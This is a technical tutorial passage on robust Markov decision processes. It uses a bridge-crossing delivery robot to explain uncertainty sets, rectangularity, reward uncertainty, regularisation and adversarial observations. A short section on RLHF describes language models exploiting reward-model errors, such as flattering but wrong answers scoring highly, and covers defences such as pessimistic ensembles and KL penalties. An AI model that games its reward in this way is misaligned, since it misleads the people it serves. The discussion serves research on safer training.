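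| Highest failure probability in the set | Worst-case value of the island | Worst-case value of crossing from the depot | Choice at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 (go on) | 8.1 | Cross |
| 0.143 | 8.57 (go on) | 7.34 | Cross |
| 0.2 | 8 (go on) | 6.4 | Local parcel |
| 0.3 | 7.5 (drop the parcel) | 5.25 | Local parcel |

The limits of 0.2 and 0.143 correspond to 185 and 1,000 logged crossings of a bridge in the earlier calculation. With the shorter log, the robot takes the local parcel and gives up 1.1 per trip if the nominal model was right. With the longer log, the robust policy is the same as the nominal one, so the robot gives up nothing.

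The robust policy also gives an action for the island, although a robot that takes the local parcel never reaches it. A robot that starts on the island should go on if the failure probability can't exceed 0.25. When the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, a single policy has the best worst case from every starting state.

### Rectangular sets

The calculation assumed that the adversary's choice on one bridge does not limit its choice on the other. Researchers call a set of kernels state-action rectangular, or (s, a)-rectangular, if it consists of every combination of permitted distributions, one for each state and action. A set is not state-action rectangular if two of its kernels can swap their distributions for one state and action and produce a kernel outside the set.

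A wider family, called state rectangular or s-rectangular, requires independence only between states. The distributions for different actions in the same state may be linked. The agent may then gain by choosing at random, so the equation has to search over the probabilities π(a) with which it takes each action:

v(s) = max over π of { min over P in U(s) of Σ π(a) Σ P(a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′) ] }

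Here U(s) contains the permitted combinations of distributions for all the actions in state s. This equation gives the best worst-case return if the set is also closed and convex. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.

Suppose the first bridge has two lanes, each with a nominal failure probability of 0.1, and ice may raise the two probabilities by at most 0.16 in total. The second bridge's failure probability stays at 0.1, so the island is worth 9. If the robot always takes the left lane, the worst case adds the full 0.16 to that lane, and crossing is worth 0.74 × 9 = 6.66. If it picks a lane by tossing a coin, the worst case adds only 0.08 to its overall chance of failure, however the 0.16 is divided, and crossing is worth 0.82 × 9 = 7.38. The robot should therefore set out and choose its lane at random. A state-action rectangular set would allow an increase of 0.16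 on both lanes at once, so crossing would be worth 6.66 however the robot chose its lane, and it would take the local parcel.

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, say that linking the actions in this way typically gives better policies, for example when the designer estimates the set from data. However, the resulting policy is random, which some users will find hard to accept. In Grand-Clément's example, a random number would decide a hospital patient's treatment. With a state-action rectangular set, the agent never needs to randomise.

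Robust value iteration converges even if the uncertainty set isn't rectangular, because the contraction argument doesn't require rectangularity. However, it may converge to the wrong values. At each state it picks the worst permitted distributions, and together these may form a kernel that the set excludes. The result is then the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. This is a valid lower bound on the return, but it can be lower than the true worst case.

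Grand-Clément also proves a converse to the earlier result that rectangularity justifies the backward calculation. For a closed convex set, the equation for state-rectangular sets gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is state rectangular. The equation may still give the right answer for particular rewards when the set is not state rectangular.

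### What rectangularity costs

Suppose the bridges face different ways, so that the wind on any day can make at most one of them bad. The failure probabilities are then 0.1 and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 0.2. Crossing both bridges has a worst-case return of 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2, which is higher than the return from the local parcel, so the robot should cross.

The robust Bellman equation gives 6.4 instead, because it allows a failure probability of 0.2 on each bridge separately. The robot then stays at home in case both bridges are bad on the same day, which the engineer had ruled out. It gives up 0.2 in the worst case and 1.1 if both bridges are good.

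This loss grows with the number of linked states. If a route crosses ten bridges and at most one is bad, the robot would get through at least 31% of the time, but the rectangular calculation gives a minimum of 11%.

Some links between states can be ignored without changing the worst case. If the same wind strikes both bridges, so that both fail with probability 0.1 or both with 0.2, both bridges are at their worst on the same day. The rectangular calculation adds days on which only one bridge is bad, but these are no worse for the robot than days on which both are, so 6.4 is the right answer. Rectangularity makes the calculation too cautious when the worst case at one state rules out the worst case at another.

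A designer can sometimes restore rectangularity by enlarging the state. In the robot example, the designer can split the island into two states, one for when the robot has already crossed the bad bridge and one for when the bad bridge may still lie ahead. Their values are 9 and 8. From the depot, the adversary can make the first bridge bad, for 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, or leave it good and keep the bad bridge for later, for 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Both give the correct value. This works because the robot goes on in either state, so it doesn't need to know which one it is in. If the best action differed between them, the result would wrongly depend on the robot being able to tell them apart.

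Other researchers have studied sets with limited links between states. Ho and colleagues mention "k-rectangular" sets, which can link the transition probabilities of different states, and factor models, in which all transition probabilities depend on a few underlying quantities.

### Why general sets are hard

For the robot, one can calculate each plan's return under each of the three kernels and compare the results. For general uncertainty sets, there is probably no efficient method, because even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

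Grand-Clément proves this by adapting an argument by Joel Goh and coauthors, based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The problem is to decide whether a map of towns and one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. No known algorithm solves it quickly on all large maps.

The proof turns the map into a robust MDP. Each town is a state, and there is only one action. The traveller starts in her home town and gets a reward of 1 whenever she is there and 0 elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains the kernels that use only the roads on the map and for which the probabilities of moving to each town, summed over all the towns she could come from, equal 1. This condition links the states, because if the probability of moving to a town is high from one state, it must be low from the others.

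The adversary lowers the return by keeping the traveller away from home. Under the linking condition, she visits all the towns she can reach equally often in the long run, so with n towns her average time between visits home is at most n steps. The return is therefore at least

1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1 / (1 − γⁿ)

The adversary can reach this bound only if she returns after exactly n steps every time, because a mix of shorter and longer absences with the same average gives a higher discounted return. That is possible only if a round trip through every town exists. With five towns and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 2.44. The trip exists if the worst-case return equals the bound and does not exist if the return is higher. An algorithm that always computed the worst-case return quickly would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

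The uncertainty set in this proof is convex and has a short description in linear equations and inequalities. The problem is hard because the adversary's choices for different towns are linked. If the adversary could choose separately for each town, the worst case would again be an ordinary MDP.

A short list of kernels avoids this difficulty, because the designer can compute a policy's return under each kernel and take the lowest. However, Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, even with only two kernels, if the policy may use its whole history.

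### When memory helps

In the earlier example with two swapped actions, one action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the agent chooses at every second step. Tossing a coin at every visit, the best it can do without memory, earns

½ · γ / (1 − γ²) ≈ 2.37 at γ = 0.9

The policy that learns from its first step earns

γ · [ ½ + γ² / (1 − γ²) ] ≈ 4.29

Only the start state has uncertain transitions, so this set is state rectangular. It isn't convex, because it contains the two kernels but none of their averages. Under one of those averages, both actions lead to the good state with probability ½, so the agent learns nothing useful from the first step, and every policy earns 2.37. If the designer also lets the adversary choose separately for each action, both actions may lead to the bad state.

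| Uncertainty set | Best worst-case return |
|---|---|
| The two kernels | 4.29 |
| The two kernels and all their weighted averages | 2.37 |
| Separate choices for the two actions | 0 |

For a state-rectangular set that isn't convex, robust value iteration finds the best policy among those without memory. For the two kernels, the version with random actions therefore gives 2.37, and the version for state-action rectangular sets gives 0. If a designer believes that exactly one of her listed scenarios is true, a standard solver will find a policy that is safe in all of them, but it will ignore what the agent could learn about which one it is in.

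### Fixed and changing kernels

The return of 4.29 also requires the kernel to stay the same. If the adversary may pick a new kernel at every visit to the start, the agent can't use its first observation to predict the second, and it can't guarantee more than 2.37. Whether a kernel is fixed depends on the source of the uncertainty. For example, a badly estimated failure rate stays the same from one trip to the next, but the weather changes.

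Grand-Clément distinguishes three kinds of changing kernel by what the adversary knows when it chooses.

- **It knows the current state and action.** The worst case is the same as for a fixed kernel in the smallest state-action rectangular set that contains the original. In the example with swapped actions, the adversary can always send the agent to the bad state, and the return is 0.
- **It knows the state but not the action.** Only the smallest state-rectangular set that contains the original matters. In the same example, the agent can protect itself by tossing a coin and earns 2.37.
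- **It chooses before seeing the state.** The links between states can then still matter.

If the original set is state-action rectangular, the three kinds of adversary are equally powerful. Against a memoryless policy, a fixed kernel can also do as much harm as a changing one. This is one reason many papers ignore the distinction.

The distinction matters for the robot if at most one bridge can be bad at a time. If the wind turns while the robot is on the island, the robot may find each bridge bad when it crosses, even though the two are never bad at the same time. The worst-case return of crossing is then 6.4 again, and the local parcel is the right choice. The engineer can rely on 7.2 only if the wind keeps the same direction for the whole trip.

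### The link to two-player games

A robust MDP with a changing kernel is a zero-sum game between the agent and an adversary. Iyengar noted this connection for state-action rectangular sets, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui. With these sets, the players take turns, and the adversary sees the agent's action before it picks the next-state distribution. State-rectangular sets correspond to the games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, in which both players move at once, so the agent may need to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

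For a closed, convex and state-rectangular set, it makes no difference who commits first:

max over π of [ min over P of R(π, P) ] = min over P of [ max over π of R(π, P) ]

There is then a policy and a kernel that are best replies to each other. With failure probabilities of up to 0.2, the robot's policy is to choose the local parcel, and the kernel is the one in which each bridge fails with probability 0.2. The robot can get at most 7 against that kernel, and no kernel can reduce the reward for the local parcel.

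The policy in such a pair can have other worst-case kernels that don't belong to any pair. Delivering the local parcel yields a reward of 7 whatever happens on the bridges, so the nominal kernel is also a worst case for that policy, but the best policy under the nominal kernel is to cross. An engineer who found a worst-case kernel for her robust policy and retrained the robot on that kernel alone could end up with the non-robust policy.

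### How many samples robust learning needs

So far we have assumed that the designer knows the nominal kernel, but a reinforcement learning agent often has to learn from samples, such as recorded simulator steps. None of these samples come from the worst-case kernel, so it isn't obvious that robust learning is as fast as ordinary learning.

Wang and Zou adapted Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. When an action leads from s to s′, their version moves the estimate a small distance towards

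r + γ · [ (1 − R)·V(s′) + R·(lowest V over all states) ]

Here V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) in state s, and R is the size of the contamination set. Setting R to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. The algorithm doesn't estimate the kernel, so it stores only one number for each state and action. With 50 states and 5 actions, it stores 250 numbers, while a table of the kernel would have 12,500.

Wang and Zou prove that the estimates converge to the robust values. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for how slowly the process forgets its starting point, the number of steps needed for an accuracy of ε is at most proportional to

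1 / [ μ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ε² ]

where μ is the frequency with which the agent visits its rarest combination of state and action. The bound matches one for ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor. It grows quickly as the agent becomes more far-sighted: raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000. This is an upper limit, and a given problem may need far fewer steps.

In 2023, Shi and co-authors compared the minimum number of samples that robust and ordinary reinforcement learning need when a simulator can supply them for any state and action. Up to logarithmic factors, the robust problem never needs more samples than the ordinary one with total variation balls, and sometimes needs fewer, but it can need far more with chi-squared balls.

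Total variation can help, probably because it brings the values of different states closer together, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of two states in an ordinary MDP can differ by up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. In a total variation ball of radius ρ, the adversary can always move probability towards the worst state, so the values can differ by at most 1/[1 − γ(1 − ρ)], or about 5.3 for a radius of 0.1. A chi-squared ball lets the adversary multiply the probability of a rare event many times over, so the worst-case value can depend heavily on events that hardly ever appear in the samples.

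All these results give the number of samples needed to find a good policy for an uncertainty set whose radius is already fixed. A designer who also wants a smaller radius needs the much larger logs discussed earlier.

### Faster algorithms

For state-action rectangular sets, a sweep of robust value iteration takes only somewhat longer than a sweep of ordinary value iteration. State-rectangular sets require more computation, because each update has to find the best random mixture of actions against an adversary that divides its changes among those actions. Earlier work solved this problem with a general-purpose optimisation solver, an approach Ho and colleagues consider suitable mainly for small models.

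Their own method, published in February 2026, covers sets in which the deviations for all the actions in a state share one budget, as with the ice on the two lanes. It replaces the full problem with a small number of simpler ones. Each is to find the distribution closest to the nominal one, among those that meet a given condition.

In the lanes example, suppose the adversary wants to lower the value of crossing to β. It has to lower both lanes to β, since the robot would otherwise use the better one. With the island worth 9, this means adding 0.9 − β/9 to the failure probability of each lane. The adversary's total budget is 0.16, so the lowest β it can reach satisfies 2 × (0.9 − β/9) = 0.16, which gives β = 7.38, the same value as before. With more next states, the smallest change that brings an action down to β is harder to compute, but one can still compute it separately for each action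 and search for the β at which these changes add up to the budget.

Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and often slower than an ordinary MDP solver by only a logarithmic factor. The algorithms handle uncertainty sets based on L1 and L2 distances and on divergences such as Kullback-Leibler. They don't apply to some state-rectangular sets, including those in which unobserved factors determine the transition probabilities.

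Linear programming is a standard way to solve ordinary MDPs, with one variable for each state, but it doesn't extend well to robust MDPs. Grand-Clément's linear program for state-action rectangular uncertainty sets with flat sides needs separate variables for every policy that uses neither memory nor randomness. With 50 states and 5 actions, there are about 10³⁵ such policies.

For larger or continuous problems, designers can use policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by making many small adjustments to its parameters. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) applies them to systems that obey differential equations. Its main algorithm looks for a nearly worst-case model before each adjustment to the policy. The number of samples it needs to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε².

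Veeravalli and colleagues also cite recent results that show how much rectangularity can matter for such methods. For problems judged by long-run average reward, the number of iterations needed to reach an error of ε grows with the logarithm of 1/ε for one method for rectangular sets, and is on the order of 1/ε⁴ for a method for non-rectangular sets. Making the error ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of iterations for the first method but multiplies the number by 10,000 for the second.

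## Allowing for errors in the reward

The calculations so far have treated the payments as exact, but the far customer's payment of 10 is also an estimate. A reward uncertainty set is the set of reward functions to which the policy must be robust. The designer applies the same max-min rule as before, but keeps the kernel at its nominal values and lets the adversary choose the reward function from this set.

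### Independent margins

In the simplest uncertainty set, each state-action pair has its own reward interval, r̂(s, a) ± δ(s, a), and the errors are independent of one another. The return is a sum of rewards with nonnegative weights, so for any policy the worst case puts every reward at the bottom of its interval. The designer can therefore subtract δ(s, a) from each r̂(s, a) and solve an ordinary MDP. The robust tree search of Dam and colleagues works this way, replacing each reward with the lowest mean in its ball of reward distributions.

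Suppose the far customer pays 10, give or take 2, and each bridge fails with probability 0.1. In the worst case the customer pays 8, so going on from the island is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Dropping the parcel on the island is worth 7.5, which is more, so the island is worth 7.5. Crossing from the depot is then worth 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, and the robot takes the local parcel for 7 instead. It would still set out for the island if the margin of error were below about 1.36.

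Wider uncertainty can make the robot take more risk. If all three payments may be 2 lower, then in the worst case the local parcel pays 5, the shop pays 5.5 and the far customer pays 8. Crossing both bridges is then worth 0.81 × 8 = 6.48 on average, which is more than 5, so the robot sets out. The lower payments reduce the value of the local delivery by the full 2, because the robot would collect that payment on every trip, but they reduce the value of the far delivery by only 1.62, because it collects that payment on 81% of trips.

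If a process never ends and every reward has the same margin of error δ, the worst case lowers the return of every policy by δ/(1 − γ). The best policy is therefore the same as it would be with no margin, so the margin adds no protection.

### Linked errors

Suppose a second customer lives next to the far one and also pays 10. The company may have promised the two of them a discount of at most 2 in total, and the engineer doesn't know how they will split it. As with the ice on the two lanes, the robot can reduce its worst-case loss by tossing a coin. Crossing is worth at least 0.81 × 8 = 6.48 on average if the robot always serves the same customer, but at least 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 if it chooses at random, so it should set out.

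To calculate such cases in general, let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits scaled down by the discount factor. The return is the sum of these visit frequencies times the rewards:

R(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

If a reward depends on the next state, r(s, a) is its average over the next states.

Write the true rewards as r̂ + e, where e is the vector of errors. The return is then the nominal return plus Σ μ(s, a) e(s, a). If the Euclidean length of e is at most ρ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that this second term can't fall below −ρ‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the square root of Σ μ(s, a)². The adversary reaches this limit by lowering each reward in proportion to how often the policy collects it. Therefore

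worst-case return = nominal return − ρ‖μ‖

A policy that relies on a few rewards has a larger ‖μ‖ than one that spreads the same number of visits over many. Limiting the errors in a different way changes the penalty. The table uses a radius of 2 and assumes that only the two far payments are uncertain. The robot collects one of them with frequency 0.81 if it always serves the same customer, or each with frequency 0.405 if it tosses a coin.

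| Limit on the two errors | Penalty | Same customer every time | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 each | 2 × sum of the frequencies | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| Euclidean length at most 2 | 2 × Euclidean length of the frequencies | 6.48 | 6.95 |
| At most 2 in total | 2 × largest frequency | 6.48 | 7.29 |

Only the last set makes the far trip better than the local parcel.

Errors that are linked across states are much easier to handle in the rewards than in the transition probabilities. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explain that the return is linear in the rewards but generally not in the probabilities, so the reward uncertainty set doesn't have to be rectangular. For a finite list of reward functions, a linear program finds the best policy. It has one variable for the visit frequency of each state-action pair, one for the worst-case return, and one inequality for each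 reward function, so a problem with 50 states and 5 actions needs 251 variables. Without rectangularity, however, the best policy may depend on the starting state.

As in the example with two swapped actions, memory can help if the agent sees its payments. In Grand-Clément's version for rewards, one action pays 1 at every step and the other pays 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. At a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin at every step earns 5 on average. Tossing a coin only at the first step, then using the first payment to identify the better action and keeping to it, earns 9.5. Adding the averages of the two reward functions to the set again removes the advantage of memory.

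When both rewards and probabilities are uncertain, the designer can combine their worst cases if the adversary chooses each separately for every state and action. If the far customer may pay 8 and each bridge may fail with probability 0.2, the robot would drop the parcel on the island, so crossing is worth 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. The problem becomes much harder when the reward depends on the next state and its error is linked to the transition probabilities. Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard in general, although the uncertainty set is convex and state rectangular.

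### The link with policy regularisation

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a term to the objective that discourages the policy from relying on a single action. Researchers often use this technique, called policy regularisation, to encourage exploration or stabilise training. It also protects against certain errors in the reward. According to *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the link between regularisation and robustness was already well established in statistical learning theory but had received little attention in reinforcement learning.

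*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) considers a set in which the reward errors at each state form a Euclidean ball of radius α, chosen independently of other states. Applying the inequality used above at each state shows that the adversary can lower the expected reward in state s by up to α‖π(s)‖, where π(s) is the vector of action probabilities. The worst-case value of a policy therefore equals its value in an ordinary MDP with a penalty of α‖π(s)‖ at every state. The penalty is α at a state where the policy always takes the same action, and α/√k where it divides its choices evenly among k actions.

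The equivalence requires a known kernel and errors that are independent between states. If the errors are linked across states, the penalty must apply to the visit frequencies instead of the action probabilities. When the equivalence holds, the agent can learn a robust policy from samples of the nominal model alone.

Derman, Geist and Mannor extended the result to uncertain transition probabilities by adding a penalty that also depends on the values of the states. On a 5 × 5 grid, their method found a policy in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.01 for ordinary planning and 118.6 for a robust planner that solved a minimisation problem at every update. The specialised algorithms described earlier would narrow the gap between the two robust methods. The convergence proof holds only for small transition errors. With 50 states and a discount factor of 0.9, the uncertainty set's Euclidean radius must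 be below about 0.016, whereas moving a tenth of the probability from one next state to another is a change of about 0.14 by the same measure.

The most common regulariser is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that the entropy-regularised return of a policy equals its worst-case return over a set of reward functions. The proof assumes finite rewards and a policy that gives every action a positive probability. The set depends on the policy, unlike the sets used so far, which the designer fixes in advance. The adversary can therefore make larger changes where the agent goes more often.

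Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, obtained a simpler description by penalising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy π₀. The objective at a state is

Σ π(a) r(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

where a smaller β means a stronger penalty. Let d(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action a, with a negative d(a) for an increase. The objective equals the worst-case reward over all changes that satisfy

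Σ π₀(a) exp( β·d(a) ) ≤ 1

Suppose the robot chooses at the depot between crossing, worth 8.1, and the local parcel, worth 7. The reference policy picks each with probability 0.5, and β is 1. The best regularised policy crosses with probability 0.75. The worst permitted change lowers the value of crossing by 0.41 and raises the value of the local parcel by 0.69, which makes both worth 7.69. This policy therefore earns an average of at least 7.69 under every change in the set.

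This guarantee doesn't cover any fall in the value of crossing if the local parcel keeps its value, because the adversary has to balance each decrease with an increase elsewhere in the same state. The set therefore excludes the case where the far customer pays 8 instead of 10. In that case, the regularised robot would earn 6.61 on average, less than the 7 it could have earned by staying.

Brekelmans and colleagues found the same balancing in a grid world that gave a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the worst case lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water. A designer worried that the pill is worth less than expected is protected against that error, but also against reward functions she may find absurd. She can choose the strength of the penalty and the reference policy, but these don't let her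 specify which errors are plausible.

Replacing this penalty with an entropy bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if the reference policy is uniform, but it changes the guarantee. With two actions, the bonus raises the objective by ln 2, from 7.69 to 8.39 in the robot's case. No policy can earn 8.39 under the original rewards, where the best route is worth 8.1, so the set for the entropy bonus can't contain those rewards. Eysenbach and Levine also state that maximum-entropy learning is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

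*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse result that for any set of reward functions, there is a single reward for which maximum-entropy learning gives a robust policy. The result has limited practical use because the designer has to solve the robust problem before she can write down that reward, which is the logarithm of the robust policy's own action probabilities.

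### Noise, wrong weights and missing features

Whether a reward set helps depends on how the error arose.

**Noise in the signal.** Suppose the payment terminal records a payment of 10 as 9 or 11 with equal probability. The average is still 10, so the noise doesn't change the expected return, and the engineer needs more records instead of a larger margin. If the terminal loses one record in ten, the recorded average is 9. More data won't remove this bias, but an interval of 9 ± 1 includes the true average of 10.

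Designers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the payment and the number of minutes a parcel is late, and one of the weights may be wrong. If the reward subtracts 0.1 per minute late and the company actually loses 0.3, a range for that weight can include the right value. The reward errors in different states are then linked, because they all come from the same weight.

Suppose the reward omits a relevant feature, such as whether parcels arrive wet. If the second bridge wets every parcel, the damage has the same effect as a lower payment, and the range of 10 ± 2 covers damage worth up to 2. If parcels get wet only in the rain and the robot's state doesn't include the weather, every reward function in the set gives the same payment for wet and dry crossings. A robust robot may then always use the bridge or never use it, but it can't learn to wait for dry weather.

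### Inverse reward design

A designer also has to decide which weights to doubt. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggested treating the reward she wrote as evidence of what she wanted in the environments she had in mind. Their robot infers a distribution over the true weights w:

P(w | designed reward) ∝ P(w) · exp( c·w·φ ) / Z(w)

Here φ contains the average feature counts that the designed reward produces in the training environment, and c measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over the other rewards she might have written. A weight vector w is likely if the designed reward leads to behaviour that scores well under w, compared with the behaviour those other rewards would produce.

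Suppose the engineer tests the delivery robot only in summer. The count for ice is then 0 under every reward she could have written, so the weight on ice cancels out of the formula. Her reward gives no evidence about that weight, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start. The robot can still learn about the weight on lateness, because that weight affects the test runs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of weight vectors from the distribution and chose the route with the best worst case over the sample. The sample acts as a finite reward uncertainty set. They tested this on Lavaland, a grid in which a robot should reach a target, favor dirt over grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps contained 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. They measured how often the robot entered the lava.

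In the easier version, the error was a wrong weight on a listed feature. The robot had an indicator for lava, but the training maps gave no information about its weight. A robot that took the designed reward literally often went through the lava, while one that inferred the weights mostly avoided it.

In the harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 measurements whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted the reward directly to these measurements, the inferring robot did about as well as in the easier version, because lava produced unusual readings and the sample included rewards that penalised them. When the reward instead relied on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse, because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target. A set of weights can therefore cover a feature the designer forgot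 if the reward's inputs still distinguish that feature from the ones the designer considered.

The experiments also compared choosing the worst reward weights separately at each step with choosing them once for the whole route. Choosing them separately amounts to using a rectangular set and is more conservative. It worked substantially better, probably because the sample of weights was small. When the weights were chosen once for the whole route, a single weight vector had to give low reward to every dangerous terrain, and the sample might not contain one.

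Worst-case planning over inferred rewards also depends on where the zero is set for each reward function. Adding a constant to all the values under one reward function doesn't change which plan is best under it, but it can change the robust choice. Suppose the far customer pays either 10 or 8, so the long route is worth 8.1 or 6.48, against 7 for the local parcel. If the local parcel is set to zero, the long route is worth 1.1 or −0.52, and the max-min rule selects the local parcel. If the long route is set to zero instead, the local parcel is worth −1.1 or 0.52, and the rule selects the long route. Inferred weights, unlike money, may have no natural zero. In Lavaland, setting the value of the average feature counts from training to zero worked best.

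Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. For example, if terrain is encoded by colour values, a weighted sum of them is unlikely to represent what the designer wants. The cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They proposed using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

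### Reward models learned from human preferences

For tasks such as answering questions, developers often train a reward model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains a language model to produce answers with high scores. As with the robot's failure log, optimisation favours answers that the reward model scores too highly.

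One precaution is to train several reward models and combine their scores pessimistically, for example by taking the lowest. The scores in this constructed example are relative to a reference answer.

| Answer | Scores from three models | Average | Average minus one standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Strange and wrong | 5.0, 4.6, −1.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
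| Flattering and wrong | 3.5, 3.4, 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Of the first two answers, the strange one has the higher average score, but the plain one scores higher under both pessimistic rules. The flattering answer scores highest under every rule because all three models overrate it. An ensemble can only guard against errors on which its members disagree, and models trained on the same comparisons may share many errors.

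In the usual preference model, the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference in scores, r(y) − r(y′), so the comparisons don't determine where each reward model puts its zero. Developers have to align the models' scores, for example by subtracting each model's score for a reference answer, before the lowest score has a clear meaning. The choice of reference answer can affect the result.

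Developers can use a distributionally robust objective earlier, when they train the reward model. They fit the model to the least favourable distribution of comparisons within a chosen distance of the collected data. That distribution might give more weight to a group of people or a topic on which the model does badly. If the distance is a Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared divergence, the distribution can't include a kind of comparison that is missing from the data.

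Developers also commonly penalise a language model for moving away from a reference model. The result of Brekelmans and colleagues applies to this penalty, and they name learning from human preferences as a relevant use. Under the penalty, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp( β·r(y) ). An answer with probability one in a million under the reference model needs a score about 11.5/β higher to become as likely as an answer with probability 0.1. This makes it harder for the language model to exploit mistakes in the scores of strange answers, but it also holds back good answers that the reference model would rarely give.

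The reward model may not recognise such an answer. Lehman and colleagues suggested that a truly new solution may lie outside the reward model's training distribution. They expected the same difficulty when the feedback comes from another AI model instead of people. To test this, they proposed adding highly unusual but objectively correct solutions to a reward-model benchmark and measuring whether reward models score them highly.

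Pessimism would probably make this problem worse, since an ensemble's members may disagree most about unfamiliar answers, and a single low score is enough to reject an answer. Where developers can check a solution directly, for example by running a program against a set of tests, they can reward the result and don't need the reward model to recognise a new approach.

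## Allowing for errors in observations and actions

A robot can have an exact model of the dynamics and rewards and still act badly because it misreads its position, or because its motors don't carry out the action the policy chose. To allow for these errors, the designer specifies which readings the agent could receive in each state, or which actions could replace the chosen one.

### The state-adversarial decision process

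The usual model for wrong readings comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In its state-adversarial MDP, each true state s has a set B(s) of states that the agent may see instead. The adversary picks a reading ν(s) from B(s), and the agent chooses its action as if that reading were true. The reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state s. When readings are numbers, B(s) is usually a ball of all readings within distance ε of the true one.

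In a state-adversarial MDP, the environment follows its nominal kernel and the adversary changes only the agent's observation of the state. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state and the adversary changes what happens next. The state-adversarial model also differs from a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which each observation has a known probability in each state, so the agent can work out which state it is probably in. The designer of a state-adversarial MDP specifies only which observations are possible, not their probabilities.

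Evaluating a fixed policy is straightforward, because the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the readings it may show. The policy's worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′) ]

and repeated substitution converges to it, as in robust value iteration. Finding the best policy is harder. The adversary can only make the agent do what its policy would do at some other reading in B(s), so a change of policy also changes what the adversary can bring about. A robust MDP has one uncertainty set for all policies.

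### Two states that look alike

Suppose the robot reaches a fork. In state L the customer lives to the left, and in state R to the right. The correct turn gives a reward of 1, the wrong turn gives 0, and the trip ends after either turn. The sensor may report L as R or R as L.

Let x be the probability that the robot turns left when it reads L, and y the probability that it turns left when it reads R. If the true state is L, the adversary shows the reading that makes a left turn less likely, so the worst-case return is min(x, y). If the true state is R, the worst-case return is 1 − max(x, y).

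| Policy | Worst case from L | Worst case from R |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the reading | 0 | 0 |
| Always turn left | 1 | 0 |
| Always turn right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | ½ | ½ |

The two worst-case returns add up to 1 − |x − y|, which is never more than 1. A policy that was best from both states would need a return of 1 from each, so no such policy exists. If the two states are equally likely at the start, the best average return is one half, and any policy that ignores the reading achieves it. If the starting state is L with probability 0.7, always turning left earns 0.7 on average. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the designer has to specify the starting probabilities before looking for the best policy.

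In the bridge example, a wrong reading matters when the best action differs between the two places the sensor confuses. Suppose the robot can either cross or stop, where stopping means delivering the local parcel if it is at the depot and dropping the parcel if it is on the island. If crossings fail with probability 0.2, stopping is better at the depot (7 versus 6.4), but crossing is better from the island (8 versus 7.5). A robot whose sensor can confuse the two places cannot achieve both 7 and 8. If crossings fail with probability 0.1, crossing is best in both places, so the same sensor fault does not reduce the robot's reward.

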